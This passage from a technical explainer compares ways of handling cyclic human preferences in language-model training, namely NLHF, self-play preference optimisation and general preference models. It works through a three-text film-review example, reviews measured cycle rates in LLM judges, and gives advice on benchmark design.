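Munos and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and predicts how often people prefer the first answer to the second. It can predict 67% for all three pairs in the cycle because it doesn't compute its predictions from a single score for each text.

Without a score to maximise, training needs another goal. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time:

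maximise over π: min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

This is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to write the preferred text.

For the three film texts, let a, b and c be the probabilities with which the policy writes A, B and C. An opponent who always writes the same text wins with these probabilities:

always A: 1/2 + (b − c)/6

always B: 1/2 + (c − a)/6

always C: 1/2 + (a − b)/6

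None of these can exceed 1/2, so b ≤ c, c ≤ a and a ≤ b. All three must be equal, so the only solution is to write each text a third of the time. An opponent who mixes texts gets an average of the three values, so no mixture wins more than half the time either.

If the reference model already writes each text a third of the time, a Bradley–Terry reward model leaves the policy at this same solution. The methods give different results when the reference model favors one text. For example, if it writes A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, the equal rewards leave the policy at those frequencies, and an opponent that always writes C beats it 62% of the time.

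In practice, NLHF also includes a KL penalty. At β = 0.1, the penalised equilibrium for the lopsided reference model is about 63% A, 7% B and 30% C. Always writing C still beats that policy 59% of the time, so NLHF gets most of its advantage over a reward model only when the penalty is weak.

The common warning that a reward model will make the policy write only one text when preferences are cyclic also depends on a weak penalty. If the three groups make up 34%, 33% and 33% of annotators, A's fitted reward is just 0.013 higher than B's. With no penalty, the policy would write only A. At β = 0.1, starting from equal shares, it would write A 38% of the time.

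### Three methods

Finding the equilibrium is harder than maximising a score because the best text depends on the opponent. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the policy against a mixture of itself and the reference model. They prove that the latest policy converges to the penalised equilibrium in a simplified setting where each text's probability can change independently.

Munos and colleagues tried their method on summarisation, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. The best version beat an RLHF baseline in 60% of comparisons. They say they did not intend this as a test of which approach is better, since the result also depends on the quality of the reward model and the preference model.

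*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) presents self-play preference optimisation (SPO). The policy produces several outputs, a judge compares them, and each output's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. PPO or a similar algorithm can then train the policy on that reward. With the lopsided policy above, C wins 62% of the time, A 50% and B 38%, so training makes C more common. Once C is more common than A, B wins more than half the time. The policy may keep circling, and the proof that SPO finds the equilibrium applies to the average of the policies over training.

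In one experiment, Swamy and colleagues simulated three groups whose rankings were each consistent but formed a cycle when combined. SPO came very close to the exact equilibrium for a range of group sizes, while training with a reward model typically ended up favouring a single option. Their experiments used small choice problems and simulated robots, not language models. To calculate a reward for text, SPO needs at least two answers to each prompt.

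Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) keep most of the convenience of a reward model in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*. Their general preference model gives each text a short list of numbers instead of one. In the simplest version, text i has two numbers, uᵢ and vᵢ, and the log odds that i beats j are

s(i, j) = uᵢvⱼ − uⱼvᵢ

If every v is 1, this becomes uᵢ − uⱼ, which is the Bradley–Terry model. If u and v can both vary, they are the coordinates of each text in a plane. Placing A, B and C at equal distances around a circle of radius 0.89 gives log odds of about 0.69 for A over B, B over C and C over A, which is the two-to-one cycle. To compare every pair among 100 texts, the network reads each text once, while a model that reads texts in pairs would read 4,950 pairs.

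Zhang and colleagues tested this on artificial cycles they built from separate ratings of qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The general preference model predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly, and Bradley–Terry models predicted 50% to 63%. A ranking can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so if the test covers all three equally, no reward model could score above 67%. The test shows that the general preference model can represent cycles, but it doesn't show that people's preferences contain them.

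The evidence from ordinary preference data is weaker. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the general preference model improved average accuracy by 7.4 percentage points with a small base model and by 1.3 with a larger one. Zhang and colleagues did not show that cycles caused these gains, which a more flexible model might achieve for other reasons.

They also trained policies with both kinds of model. With the small base model and their own training method, the final win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 48.3% for the general preference model and 44.2% for Bradley–Terry. But the answers were 20% longer, and correcting for length reversed the order, to 37.7% for the general preference model and 42.2% for Bradley–Terry.

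Two numbers per text are also too few to represent some patterns, such as a cycle plus one text that beats everything in it. On the circle, a text beats only those within the next half-turn, and three texts in a cycle can't all fit within one half-turn. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) trained models on data with this pattern, and the two-number version failed to learn the cycle.

### How often cycles occur

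Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) is the classic evidence that individuals can have cyclic preferences. His participants chose between gambles in which a bigger prize came with a lower chance of winning. Some took the bigger prize when the chances were close and the better chance when they were far apart, which can produce a cycle. A reader might similarly prefer the warmer of two reviews unless it is much longer. However, Tversky selected participants who had shown this tendency in a preliminary test, so his study doesn't measure how common it is.

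Much of the argument about cycles in group preferences is theoretical. Three texts have six possible rankings, and Liu and colleagues found by simulation that about 6% of the ways to divide a population among these rankings produce a cycle. They also proved that, with at least three annotators who rank texts independently and partly at random, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% as the number of texts grows. But one cycle among thousands of texts may not affect training much. Real annotators also agree on many comparisons, such as a coherent review against gibberish, which makes cycles less likely.

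Direct measurements of cycles in human preference data are hard to find. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that there is no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. Ordinary datasets are poorly suited to finding them, because an annotator who ranks several answers at once cannot produce a cycle, and when each pair has only one label, chance alone can produce many cycles. A proper test would need labels for all three pairs of the same three texts, with perhaps 100 annotators per pair, so that a true two-to-one majority would be about 3.5 standard errors from 50%.

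Researchers have measured cycles more often in language models that act as judges. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo compare answers from sets of three models. Its choices were intransitive on 4% of instructions when the gaps between the models were large, and on 8.5% when all three were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 21% to 23% in every case, close to the 25% that coin flips would give. GPT-4 Turbo's choices, averaged over all instructions, contained no cycles among 20 models.

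Other studies found similar or lower rates for capable judges. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* reports 2% for GPT-4o on one dataset. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) tested four judges on news summaries and found overall rates of 0.8% to 4.1%, with most violations in a few documents.

Some published figures look much higher because they measure violations per set of several answers rather than per triple. *TrustJudge* (2025) reports that its method reduced transitivity violations in sets of five answers by 11 to 37 percentage points, so the original rates were at least that high. Five answers contain ten triples. If each triple had an independent 4% chance of a cycle, 34% of the sets would contain at least one.

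*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested whether models' choices between violations of seven moral principles fit a consistent ranking. For the four most serious levels of violation, Llama 4 failed seven of eight tests, but each failure involved cycles in only one or two of the 35 possible triples of principles (3% to 6%). Presenting the same situations in the opposite order often changed which principles formed the cycle, so some cycles probably came from the order rather than a stable preference.

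Near ties seem to cause most of the cycles. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites a finding that ties account for 85% to 90% of judges' transitivity violations. The same research found that more capable judges aren't always more consistent, although in Xu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 Turbo was far more consistent than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### The case for ignoring cycles

If most cycles are near ties, they do very little harm. Munos and colleagues' summarisation results contain a cycle like this. The RLHF baseline beats a self-play policy 51.1% of the time, that policy beats one that averages over its training history 51.2% of the time, and the averaged policy beats the baseline 51.0% of the time. The margins are small enough that the cycle could be due to chance. Even if it is real, any of the three policies will lose to the best of the other two only about 51% of the time.

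A cycle also matters only if no other text beats all the texts in it. In the film example, the policy could write "loved it, thank you", which is as positive as A, as short as B and as polite as C. All three annotators would prefer it to the other texts. Liu and colleagues prove that when a majority prefers one text to each of the others, the Nash equilibrium without a penalty is to write only that text, even if the others form a cycle. A policy that can write anything can often find such a compromise.

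Treating cycles as errors has worked well in some experiments. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) removed cycles from preference data and got better results when choosing answers, ranking models and training models to follow instructions. It concludes that most of the cycles were noise. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, repairing cycles did little to improve the ranking of summarisation systems because there were few cycles to repair.

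Methods designed for cycles also have drawbacks. When Swamy and colleagues flipped some labels at random, SPO did noticeably worse than a reward model on some tasks, probably because a reward model averages out some of the noise. This matters in practice because human data is certain to contain label noise, while large cycles are still mostly hypothetical.

This is a good reason to use an ordinary reward model by default, but it relies heavily on AI judges. A single judge's rate of cycles is weak evidence about groups of people who want different things, who are the most likely to produce two-to-one cycles. Removing cycles could also look beneficial because the benchmark assumes a ranking. The case for ignoring cycles is weakest when groups care about qualities that no single text can combine, such as opposing positions on a political question.

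### What a classifier benchmark can test

A sentiment or toxicity benchmark can show whether a method designed for cyclic preferences also works when there are no cycles. If a single score explains all the preferences, the policy that no other policy beats is the one with the highest score, so the method should find it. Swamy and colleagues ran this kind of test on simulated robots with known rewards, and SPO learned at least as fast as training with a reward model. A similar test on film reviews would have to compare policies at equal KL divergence rather than at equal β, because NLHF rewards a text for its probability of winning, which can't exceed 1, and so its β isn't equivalent to the β used with log odds.

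Such a benchmark cannot show that handling cycles helps. If a general preference model beats a Bradley–Terry model on classifier labels, the advantage must come from something else, possibly random label flips. In the earlier example with 20% flips, where A scores higher than B and B higher than C, the log odds are 1.39 for all three pairs, which a Bradley–Terry model can't fit exactly.

*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) describes how to split such preferences into a part that follows a ranking and a part that runs in a cycle. Here, the ranking part is 0.92 for each neighbouring pair and 1.85 for A over C. The cyclic part adds 0.46 to A over B and to B over C, and subtracts 0.46 from A over C. The cyclic part is too small to make C beat A, so the preferences as a whole don't form a cycle. A Bradley–Terry model can fit only the ranking part. A general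 preference model can fit both parts, so it could win on this benchmark by fitting the pattern of the flips.

To test for the intended benefit, a student can use the three simulated annotators and limit the policy to a fixed list of texts, so that it can't write a compromise that pleases everyone. The reference model should favour one text, because if it gave them all equal shares, the ordinary method would already start at the equilibrium. The student should report how often the best opposing text beats the trained policy. In the lopsided example, the exact figures are 62% for a Bradley–Terry reward model, 59% for NLHF at β = 0.1 and 50% for NLHF without a penalty.
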